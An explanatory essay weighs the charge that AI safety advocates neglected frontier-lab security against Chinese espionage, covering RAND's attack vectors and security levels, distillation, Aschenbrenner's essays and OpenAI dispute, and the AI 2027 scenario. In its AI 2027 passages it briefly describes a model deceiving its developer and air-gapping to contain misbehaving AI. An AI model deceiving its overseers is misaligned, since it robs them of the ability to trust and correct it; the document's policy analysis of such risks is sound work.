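# The charge that AI safety advocates neglected lab security against Chinese espionage

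## What the charge is and what there is to steal

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, critics have accused safety-minded people in and around these labs of leaving the models and the research behind them open to theft by the Chinese state, while worrying about AI escaping human control and seeking talks with China about that danger. The accusation combines three claims that need separate evidence.

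One part of the charge is that the labs are insecure, meaning that a determined state could steal what they most want to keep. The evidence on this includes court records, known break-ins, staff testimony and outside ratings of the labs' defences. A clean public record would be weak evidence that the labs are secure. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

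Another claim is that the AI safety community neglected the problem. That community consists of the researchers, funders, organisations and lab staff whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The relevant evidence is what they wrote, paid for and built, and how early they did so. A lab's weak defences do not prove that the community neglected security, because a company may skimp on it to save money and avoid slowing research, whatever its safety staff have asked for.

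The remaining claim is that engagement with China helped cause the neglect. Engagement means official or unofficial dialogue or joint work on AI safety with Chinese scientists, companies or officials. To support the claim, a critic would need evidence such as a lab rejecting a security measure to avoid offending Chinese counterparts, or a funder paying for dialogue at the expense of security work. Showing that some people who favour dialogue also work at badly defended companies is not enough. A dialogue participant who let a secret slip would do real harm, but that would not explain why a lab had left its servers exposed.

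Most published critics focus on the labs' poor security. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), Mahmood's testimony to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, calls current protection of the models "likely insufficient" and names compromised insiders and hacking as the most serious threats. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the best-known statement of the charge, also blames the labs. A commentary in the defence-policy outlet *War on the Rocks* (2025) comes closer to the claim of neglect. It discusses the dangers listed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including loss of control, and calls the chance that China reaches advanced AI first, perhaps through espionage, "at least as important". Sceptics of engagement with China may have different complaints. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the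 Washington think tank R Street, objects to binding commitments that finance officials might negotiate, but accepts that dialogue itself is not a bad choice for America.

### The people in question

Membership of the safety community is informal, and some members criticize lab security themselves. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity close to the community, published *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a long interview with the RAND report's lead author. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion board that many members use, is titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

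The people who favour engagement partly overlap with this group. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, convenes unofficial meetings of American and Chinese AI experts, known as "Track 2" dialogues, and has urged the two governments to open their own talks. Guest and Williams (2024), who come from safety research, asked in *Topics for track IIs* what participants in these meetings could discuss without leaking sensitive information. Leading figures from China's AI community also attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, and supported a global statement on the risk of human extinction from AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

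An engineer who secures a lab's servers may have no opinion about Beijing, and a China scholar may want talks for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. Some institutions work on both lab security and engagement with China. RAND funded its report on model theft with gifts from supporters, and it also published a commentary in favour of engagement. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) advises keeping to subjects such as incident reporting, because many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable.

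### What a thief could take

Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who copied the file would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout of its network, to run the model. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy would also run without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The file's size gives defenders some help, because several terabytes of data are hard to move without anyone noticing.

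Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the report on weights, includes in them everything from the design of a network to ways of cleaning its training data and running the finished model more cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance, a factor of about 2.8 per year. At that rate, a lab that kept two years of improvements to itself would need an eighth of the computing power of a rival that had made none.

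A stolen method is worth less than stolen weights at first, but may be worth more later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. A rival that obtained the technique before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. It would still have needed chips, data and good engineers, so the same secret is worth much more to a well-equipped Chinese company than to a criminal gang. A secret's value also doesn't depend on its length. Someone could learn some of the most important ideas in the field by overhearing a phone call, whereas a full training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code.

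Designs for chips and data centres are also targets, because a rival could learn from them how to make thousands of processors work as one machine. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips despite American export controls. This smuggling is part of the wider contest over technology, but a lab could not stop it by guarding its own servers better.

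Finally, model outputs are the answers that a lab sells to its customers. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, without needing the stronger model's weights. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had warned about the practice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, much of what China has gained came through a service that the labs offer to the public, and better security for the weights would not have prevented it. Lohn considers it uncertain whether distillation breaks American statutes on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage.

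China's desire for all this is less certain than the charge implies. Lohn describes Chinese incentives as mixed, because Beijing blocks American AI services, promotes domestic chips even when this causes shortages, and favours cheap models that are good enough for wide use over the most capable model at any cost. He thinks China had limited reason to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing for two reasons. Leading models now help their owners break into computer systems. Also, Anthropic's Mythos was not open to the public when he testified in April 2026, and a foreign government could examine a model like that only by stealing it.

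### How a thief could take it

For its report on weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at the file, in nine categories. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use or, failing that, if experts said attackers had used it in secret or probably would soon. Only 15 of the 38 are conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Seven depend on physical access, five on influencing people and three on suppliers. The other eight involve tapping networks and signals or are specific to AI, such as distillation.

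Most people picture theft by remote intrusion. In Operation Aurora, which Lohn counts among China's 2009 campaigns, hackers reached the trade secrets of Google and other American companies by sending deceptive messages to chosen recipients. Chinese hackers remain formidable. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to get into several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

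An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or commits sabotage. Mahmood told Congress that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages of the company's AI secrets, including material on how its data centres work, and that a federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

Suppliers matter because labs depend on other companies' equipment. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that chips are largely made and packaged in Taiwan, and warns that a national AI project built from existing components might install Chinese "trojan horses" in its own data centres. This is a forecast, but anyone can already buy a tool for exploiting physical access. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

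Hiring researchers transfers their knowledge without anyone handing over a file. Lohn cites the Thousand Talents Program, through which the Chinese state has used rewards to attract researchers to China. An attacker can also get its own agent hired at the target, which RAND's list calls "candidate placement". Distillers can work without a recruit or a break-in, by sending a model questions through paid accounts as any customer does. According to Mahmood, Anthropic reported that distillers had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

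The list of ways to steal algorithmic secrets is longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 vectors, including six they added because ideas, unlike a huge file, can be passed on by word of mouth or by sight. These six include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of a researcher in conversation. The experts at their workshop worried most about human intelligence, which means bribing, pressuring and befriending people to get information.

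### The five security levels

RAND also proposed a scale from SL1 to SL5 that defines each level by the attacker a system should be able to stop. The figures below for people, time and money are RAND's rough upper bounds for each kind of attack.

- SL1: "amateur attempts". One person with limited training, several days and $1,000.
- SL2: most "professional opportunistic efforts". One capable professional, several weeks and $10,000.
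- SL3: "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million, or an employee with fewer resources but real access.
- SL4: "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". A hundred specialists, a year and $10 million, with a state's help, such as the power to intercept communications.
- SL5: "most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". A thousand specialists, several years and $1 billion, with skills years ahead of anything public.

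RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. A lab that wants to withstand routine Chinese espionage therefore needs SL4, and SL5 if Beijing makes that lab a priority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts both companies at or just below level three of a five-level scale. SL2 is not meant to stop a lab's own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

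A lab's failure to reach SL5, the top of the scale, does not show that its people neglected security. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security agencies. The middle levels are a fairer test because they require measures a company can take by itself: keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them, and running a programme to catch insiders. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

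The levels in the 2024 report apply only to weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel set for algorithmic secrets and note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. A single rating for a company may therefore describe the security of only one of the things a spy would want.

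## The argument that weak security defeats safety work

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after working on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. One chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", argues that anyone worried about runaway AI should worry about Chinese spies first. He thought the labs might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do skilled intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, which would far surpass people, before the end of the decade.

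### From a copied file to lost time

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of all the money and labour that went into it. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis obtaining a duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

He then argues that states can do the copying. As evidence, he lists past operations by intelligence agencies and lesser hackers, who have broken into iPhones using only a phone number, altered Google's source code and taken 22 million security clearance files from the US government. These cases show that states can get into well-defended systems, but none of them involved stealing a frontier model's weights.

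He argues that theft would wipe out the American lead. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems build better successors faster and faster. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the stolen copy to start its own explosion.

The lead matters for safety because a country that is far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would mean a headlong race. He gives the example of using a lead for six extra months of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A country 12 to 24 months ahead could take those six months and still be 6 to 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind.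 He concludes that almost nothing else people do for AI safety will matter unless the labs fix their security.

The chapter also makes two arguments that don't depend on a race. A terrorist group or rogue state with a stolen model could strip out the developer's safeguards, undoing the work that went into them. Security measures against theft can also help contain a badly behaved AI. Aschenbrenner wants labs to build and test superintelligence on "air-gapped" machines, which have no connection to outside networks.

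### Why secrets need protection before weights

Weights are worth stealing only once the model is powerful, and Aschenbrenner concedes that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China. Algorithmic secrets are valuable earlier because labs reuse them in later models. If a lab discovers a technique in 2024 that AGI will depend on in 2027, spies who learn it in 2024 have three years to build on it, and securing the servers in 2027 won't undo that. He therefore thinks algorithmic secrets need the strictest protection years before weights do. Work on protecting weights can't wait until 2027 either, because he expects the new hardware and data centres to take years.

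The secrets he had in mind were ways past the "data wall", the point at which labs run out of good human text to train on. He named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and synthetic data, which models generate themselves. He predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He wrote that a spy needed only to go to San Francisco parties or look through office windows.

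### What the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner measures the value of secrets in computing power. A method that cuts the computing power needed to a tenth is worth as much as having ten times as many chips. In another chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that methods improve by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, they improve tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four, which matches his estimate that well-guarded secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power.

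| Lead in methods | Equivalent advantage in computing power |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

He compares this with American export controls on chips, which he estimates make computing power about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. A year's worth of leaked methods would offset that handicap. If a Chinese lab had the same budget as an American one but lacked methods worth a factor of ten, the chip controls and the missing methods together would put it 30 times behind. Stealing the methods would cut the gap to a factor of three.

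The evidence for the rate is weaker than these calculations suggest. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the best data come from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and that data on language models are scarcer, though similar. Using the slower rate given earlier for language models, a factor of about 2.8 a year, would make little difference, lengthening the two years to about 2.2 and the four years to about 4.5.

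Far more important, the sums count only methods China doesn't already have. Stolen secrets would be worth ten times the computing power only if American labs were two years ahead in methods. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, put the overall American lead at eight months in 2026. Methods improve by a factor of about 2.2 in eight months, so if the two countries' methods are that far apart, China would gain less by stealing everything than it loses to the chip controls.

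The gain in ability from a tenfold increase in effective compute is also a rough estimate. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the gain at about one standard deviation of human ability, "with big error bars", partly by comparing the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a typical exam, that would lift an average candidate above roughly five-sixths of the others.

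Some people object that strict security would slow American labs down. Aschenbrenner replies that keeping 90 percent of the usual progress is better than having all of it stolen. At the rate of progress he estimates, a lab that loses a tenth of its speed would improve its methods about eightfold in two years instead of tenfold. He admits that no lab wants to slow down alone, since it would fall behind the other American labs, and he calls the problem a "tragedy of the commons". He proposes requiring every lab to adopt strict security.

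### What state-proof security would require

Aschenbrenner thinks companies could stop ordinary economic espionage by themselves. Quantitative trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. He believes companies would need government help to stop a full Chinese effort. An unnamed security expert told him that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it could probably succeed despite an all-out private security effort.

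His list of what state-proof security would require includes:

- air-gapped data centres with guards and fortifications like those of the most secure military bases, for running models as well as training them
- new ways of encrypting data inside the hardware, and close checks on every supplier
- offices for all researchers in the sealed rooms that governments use for secret intelligence
- security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave
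- approval by several people before anyone can run code
- strict limits on outside software, and continual test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency.

Some of these measures are ordinary good practice on a larger scale. The restrictions on staff are a much bigger change, because researchers would live more like weapons scientists than software company employees.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* turns the argument into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025 as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. The leading American company, OpenBrain, begins 2026 with defences at RAND's SL2 and later reaches SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence believes it can perhaps steal the weights only once before OpenBrain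 tightens its security, so China's leaders must decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one.

China waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research into better methods. A monitoring system detects the transfer too late to stop it. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to help guard the company and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage.

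By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. It still works at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain alone has 20 percent. Then OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model is deceiving the company and asks to stop using it. Others object that DeepCent is just two months behind. In this story, the theft harms safety by giving people inside the American company a reason to ignore a warning.

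The plot depends on assumptions that one co-author, Dean (2025), set out separately in *Security Forecast*. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at the second security level for weights in December 2024, partly because he assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a company worked with the weights. He also assumed that spies had compromised five of the 1,000 people with access to a leading lab's secrets in 2024 (0.5 percent), and would compromise 20 of 2,000 (1 percent) by 2026. He took the starting rate from the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, which is a weak basis for a forecast about a software company.

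Dean agrees with Aschenbrenner that secrets are harder to protect than weights. He imagines a spy who needs to steal only one kilobyte, about half a page of text, to get the month's most valuable ideas, but two terabytes to get the weights. Dean calls this a millionfold difference, but by his figures it is two billionfold. He expects a lab to need about a year to move from the third security level to the fifth, even with top-priority government help. A lab that started only after a theft would be exposed for most of that year, while AI, on his assumptions, was improving faster than ever.

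The story also shows security measures harming safety work. After the theft, the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they will talk to the press. One spy, who isn't a Chinese national, still gets through. The *AI 2027* summary warns that secrecy could leave a small group of officials and executives making decisions that nobody outside can check, a risk that Aschenbrenner's list doesn't address.

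*AI 2027* supports the argument only as far as its assumptions are right. Its authors chose 2027 as the most likely year, though their median forecasts were later, and in July 2025 they pushed back their forecast for the automation of coding by about a year and a half. A later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, repeats the assumption that spies in every leading American company help China to steal Agent-2, so it is not independent evidence for that assumption.

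### Arnold's case for military-grade rules

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about the harm done by government secrecy, wanted Congress and the White House to impose this kind of security. His starting point is that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. He wrote just after the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that favoured light regulation.

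Arnold wants three tiers of rules. Low-risk models would remain unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety evaluations and keep sensitive assets such as weights secret. High-risk models would need government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. The tests for the top tier would include a model's ability to plan, act by itself and resist attempts to change its goals. Safety researchers worry about the same abilities, so models that are hard to control would also be among those the state guards most closely.

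Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that the law require labs to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold thinks this is useful but no defence against spies. He prefers a bill that would have the NSA write a security "playbook" for advanced AI, and he wants the government to share the cost of better defences.

His evidence for the present danger is weaker than his proposal. He relies heavily on Gladstone AI's report and writes that Chinese intelligence "probably" already has access to important secrets. He also quotes a description of the labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", but critics can repeat such a phrase without adding new evidence. The same words appear in *Situational Awareness*, in a passage by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who adds that China downloads the labs' research every night and calls this "my own assumption".

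### Stolen weights without chips

A thief needs chips to use a stolen model. Running a few copies takes few chips, but automating AI research takes far more. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of one model, and its research into methods goes only four times as fast. McGuire estimated that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The scenario gives China 12 percent of the world's total in the same year, but that figure also counts smuggled and older foreign chips. If McGuire's figure is the better guide to what China could use, stolen weights would help its research much less than the scenario supposes.

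Aschenbrenner replies that China could make up the difference by building power stations and data centres faster than America. He calls leaked secrets "a much bigger deal" than export controls. McGuire regards computing power as the most important input and thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Their disagreement affects what a government should do first, although it could guard both chips and secrets.

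Chips matter less if the thief wants to use the stolen model as a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. A state could use a model like that against chosen targets without running hundreds of thousands of copies.

### Whether a lead would go to safety

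Aschenbrenner's premise about time holds only if someone is willing to use that time for safety. He complains that commercial interests win at the labs whenever security requires a trade-off, which is a reason to doubt that the same companies would give up months of progress for safety. *AI 2027* places other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. A company with a two-year lead over China would still feel pressure from a domestic competitor that close behind. The tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner sees in security also applies to safety, and better security alone would not solve it.

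Some people who want a large lead would use it differently. Dodge and Hochberg want America to move "as quickly as possible" to keep its military advantage. McGuire would use a longer lead to bargain, because he thinks Beijing would accept limits on AI only if it saw the gap widening and feared what American models could do. That might also help safety, but it would require talks with China.

The two endings of *AI 2027* both begin when OpenBrain is two months ahead. In one, OpenBrain carries on and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the United States pools its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and returns to a design whose reasoning people can monitor. The short lead makes the second choice harder but still possible. A secure lead gives the people in charge an opportunity for safety work, which they may or may not take.

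### How long a secret lasts

Aschenbrenner's historical example supports secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly in Heidelberg, had no published result to check against, and concluded that it would not work. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. But Fermi's silence made the difference only because Bothe had made a mistake, since a correct measurement would have shown the Germans that graphite could work.

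Aschenbrenner's closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, opens with a quotation that weighs against this argument. James Chadwick, who wrote the British government's 1941 report on the atomic bomb, recalled realising that "sooner or later these ideas could not be peculiar to us". Rivals who work on the same problem tend to find the same answers, and researchers carry what they know to new jobs. Aschenbrenner had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper to offer them work.

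The new methods he wanted to protect did not stay exclusive for long. In January 2025, seven months after his essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems. R1's release doesn't show whether a leak was responsible. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models, and its engineers may also have worked out much of the method themselves. Better security would have helped only with whatever part came from a leak.

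Short-lived secrets can still be worth guarding, since a few months' delay may matter at a critical time. But guarding a secret delays a rival only by the time the rival would need to find it independently. Aschenbrenner's factors of 10 and 100 require delays of years.

### The objection to the timetable

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) attacked the best-known part of *Situational Awareness*, its forecast of AGI by 2027. Writing for the legal and security website Lawfare, Kannegieter argued that the forecast depended on unproven leaps. He wrote that language models invented facts and could not reason about unfamiliar problems, and that good training data might run out by about 2028. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave AI an even chance of automating complex work such as their own by 2060. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment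 fund based on the forecast.

Kannegieter worried that leaders who believed the fate of the world would be settled within three years might nationalise the labs or exclude foreign researchers, damaging the collaboration that could make AI safer. He thought that with another decade, scientists could make progress on alignment and governments could build trust. Other critics add that describing AI development as a race makes a race more likely.

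Much of his technical evidence is now out of date. In 2024 he wrote that models failed at simple adjustments to computer code, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. His doubts about models' reasoning are no longer very reassuring. His warning about costly measures taken in a panic doesn't depend on those examples and still has force.

He did not argue that the labs were secure, and most of the case for better security holds even if his timetable is right. A stolen model can help hackers long before AGI exists. Secure data centres take years to build, and Aschenbrenner expects gradual improvement to disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown. A later date for AGI weakens the case for the harshest measures Aschenbrenner proposes. A lab can limit access to its weights now at modest cost, but moving every researcher into a sealed room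 is hard to justify unless the danger is close.

### Whom these writers accuse

Aschenbrenner blames the labs for their weak security. He had worked on a safety team, and OpenAI dismissed him before he wrote the essay. He says that "startup attitudes and commercial interests" take priority whenever security requires trade-offs, and he treats better security as necessary for safety. His one direct complaint about people who fear AI catastrophe comes in *Parting Thoughts*, where he credits the "doomers" with foresight but says that they "fail to engage with the very real authoritarian threat". He makes this version of the neglect charge in half a sentence, without examples. He does not blame dialogue with China for the labs' weak security in either chapter.

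*AI 2027* doesn't blame the safety community either. Several of the people who wrote it belong to that community, and one did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the story, OpenBrain's security is weak because it is a fast-growing technology company. Arnold blames light regulation and the lobbyists and politicians who defend it.

Only a handful of named critics blame engagement with China. The earliest such criticism is a 2024 commentary in Force Distance Times, which responded to the Biden administration's interest in working with China on AI safety. It cites a 2006 agreement that put a Westinghouse reactor at the centre of China's nuclear programme. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Theft did accompany cooperation in that case, but Westinghouse was working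 with China on the technology itself. A lab helping a Chinese partner build a frontier model would be a closer parallel than cooperation on AI safety.

Dodge and Hochberg make the broadest accusation. They call international frameworks for governing AI "an attack vector" through which China can obtain technology and slow its rivals. Their precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. They say that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section making this case and that they edited it. They object to treaties and technology sharing, but don't trace the labs' weak security to either. Researchers who favour cooperation have looked for subjects that carry less of this risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests cooperating on ways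 to verify agreements and on shared protocols.

Similar criticism came in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scientists to discuss AI's "existential threat". Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Andreessen both objected. Andreessen has thus argued both that the labs are insecure and that Americans should not hold such meetings, but he made the two complaints separately. Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy* reported that Senator Dave McCormick cited China's record of espionage. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, Stoll noted that one guest taught at Tsinghua University, which she linked to Chinese cyber-espionage. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy,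 according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. All of these critics were attacking a public discussion organised by a senator, who has no control over how OpenAI or Anthropic guards its servers.

McGuire shares the suspicion and says that Beijing treats safety talks as a chance to get technology. When the two governments held such talks in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He would still accept a dialogue confined to safety, provided that Washington tightened those controls at the same time. None of these critics names a lab that weakened its security, or put off improving it, for the sake of talks with China.

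## What insiders and investigators said about the labs

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both assume that the labs are easy to steal from. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who worked at the labs and from investigators who interviewed them. Aschenbrenner is the most useful of these sources because he spoke under his own name and described specific events that OpenAI could respond to.

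### The memo to OpenAI's board

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview recorded for the June 2024 release of his essays, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security in 2023. He considered the security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he described as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

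Within days, Aschenbrenner says, the leadership made clear that it was very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had begun pressing it about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for going to the board. He says the HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he was probably not at his most diplomatic. He also says that managers kept calling security their top priority but did not put serious resources into basic measures.

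OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, after a company lawyer had questioned him about his views on AGI and security and about his team's loyalty. The main allegation was that he had leaked a document he had written about the preparations needed on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says that he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that colleagues shared safety ideas like this all the time. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. It also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document.

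Leopold Aschenbrenner says that his security memo earned him a warning, and that OpenAI told him this earlier warning was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* put the memo first and the alleged leak second. The article retells his interview, so it doesn't corroborate his account.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded in a New York Times story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran, as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). She said that the company appreciated his concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said that it disagreed with his descriptions of its security. Both sides therefore agree that he complained about security while he worked there, but they disagree about whether he lost his job because of it. His recollection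 is the only source for the HR remark.

The two accounts also conflict over the incident. The newspaper linked it to a hacker's intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023, and Bourgeois said the company had told its board about that intrusion before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, he can't have written a memo as an employee a few weeks before it happened. He may have confused the order of events, OpenAI may have its dates wrong, or he may have meant a different incident. There is slight support for the last possibility in a footnote to Patel's transcript, which notes that an item once linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant but does not identify the right one. Until that incident is identified, the known intrusion is weak evidence for his story.

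Aschenbrenner worked on controlling advanced AI, not on defending OpenAI's network, so he was better placed to see how managers received a warning than to judge whether the servers would withstand a foreign intelligence service. He also stood to gain from attention. His new investment firm had backing from Patrick and John Collison, among others, and Goldman's profile of him in Fortune (2025) described a $1.5 billion hedge fund and considerable influence in Washington. But he says he turned down nearly a million dollars in OpenAI equity because he didn't want to sign the agreement that came with it, which suggests he believed what he was saying, even if he could have been mistaken.

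Aschenbrenner's account complicates the charge against the safety community, because he worked on a safety team when he complained about Chinese espionage, and the resistance he describes came from management and HR. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who follows AI safety closely, took his side in *OpenAI #8* and called it "totally absurd" to describe the memo's concern as racist. The HR remark, if accurate, is the closest this testimony comes to showing that sensitivity about China got in the way of security. But an HR employee's worry about prejudice is different from a wish to keep up a dialogue with Chinese scientists, and Aschenbrenner doesn't connect the two.

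Some lab leaders thought less was at stake. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might help a bad actor "down the road". That view could justify spending less on guarding today's model, but it is a weaker reason to spend less on guarding algorithmic secrets, which labs reuse in later models.

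### Gladstone's first inquiry

Gladstone AI, which advises federal agencies, is run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. Between 2022 and early 2024 they investigated the national security risks of frontier AI in coordination with the State Department. They met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and described some of what they heard to The Washington Times (2024). To protect their sources, they would not say which lab had which problem.

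Jeremie Harris's best-known example was of staff working on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. The brothers also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. The newspaper pointed out that working in a café is normal at American technology companies. A laptop may only connect to a model on a distant server, so working in a café doesn't mean that anyone carried model weights out of the building. The greater danger is that a stranger could read algorithmic secrets off the screen, or that a thief could use the laptop to get into the lab's systems. Harris did not say how many people worked in cafés or what they were working on.

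The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the views of the US government and was "just one of many sources" that officials might consult. Google DeepMind said that it took security seriously and that safety had always been a core element of its work, a statement too general to confirm or rebut any claim about laptops. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper.

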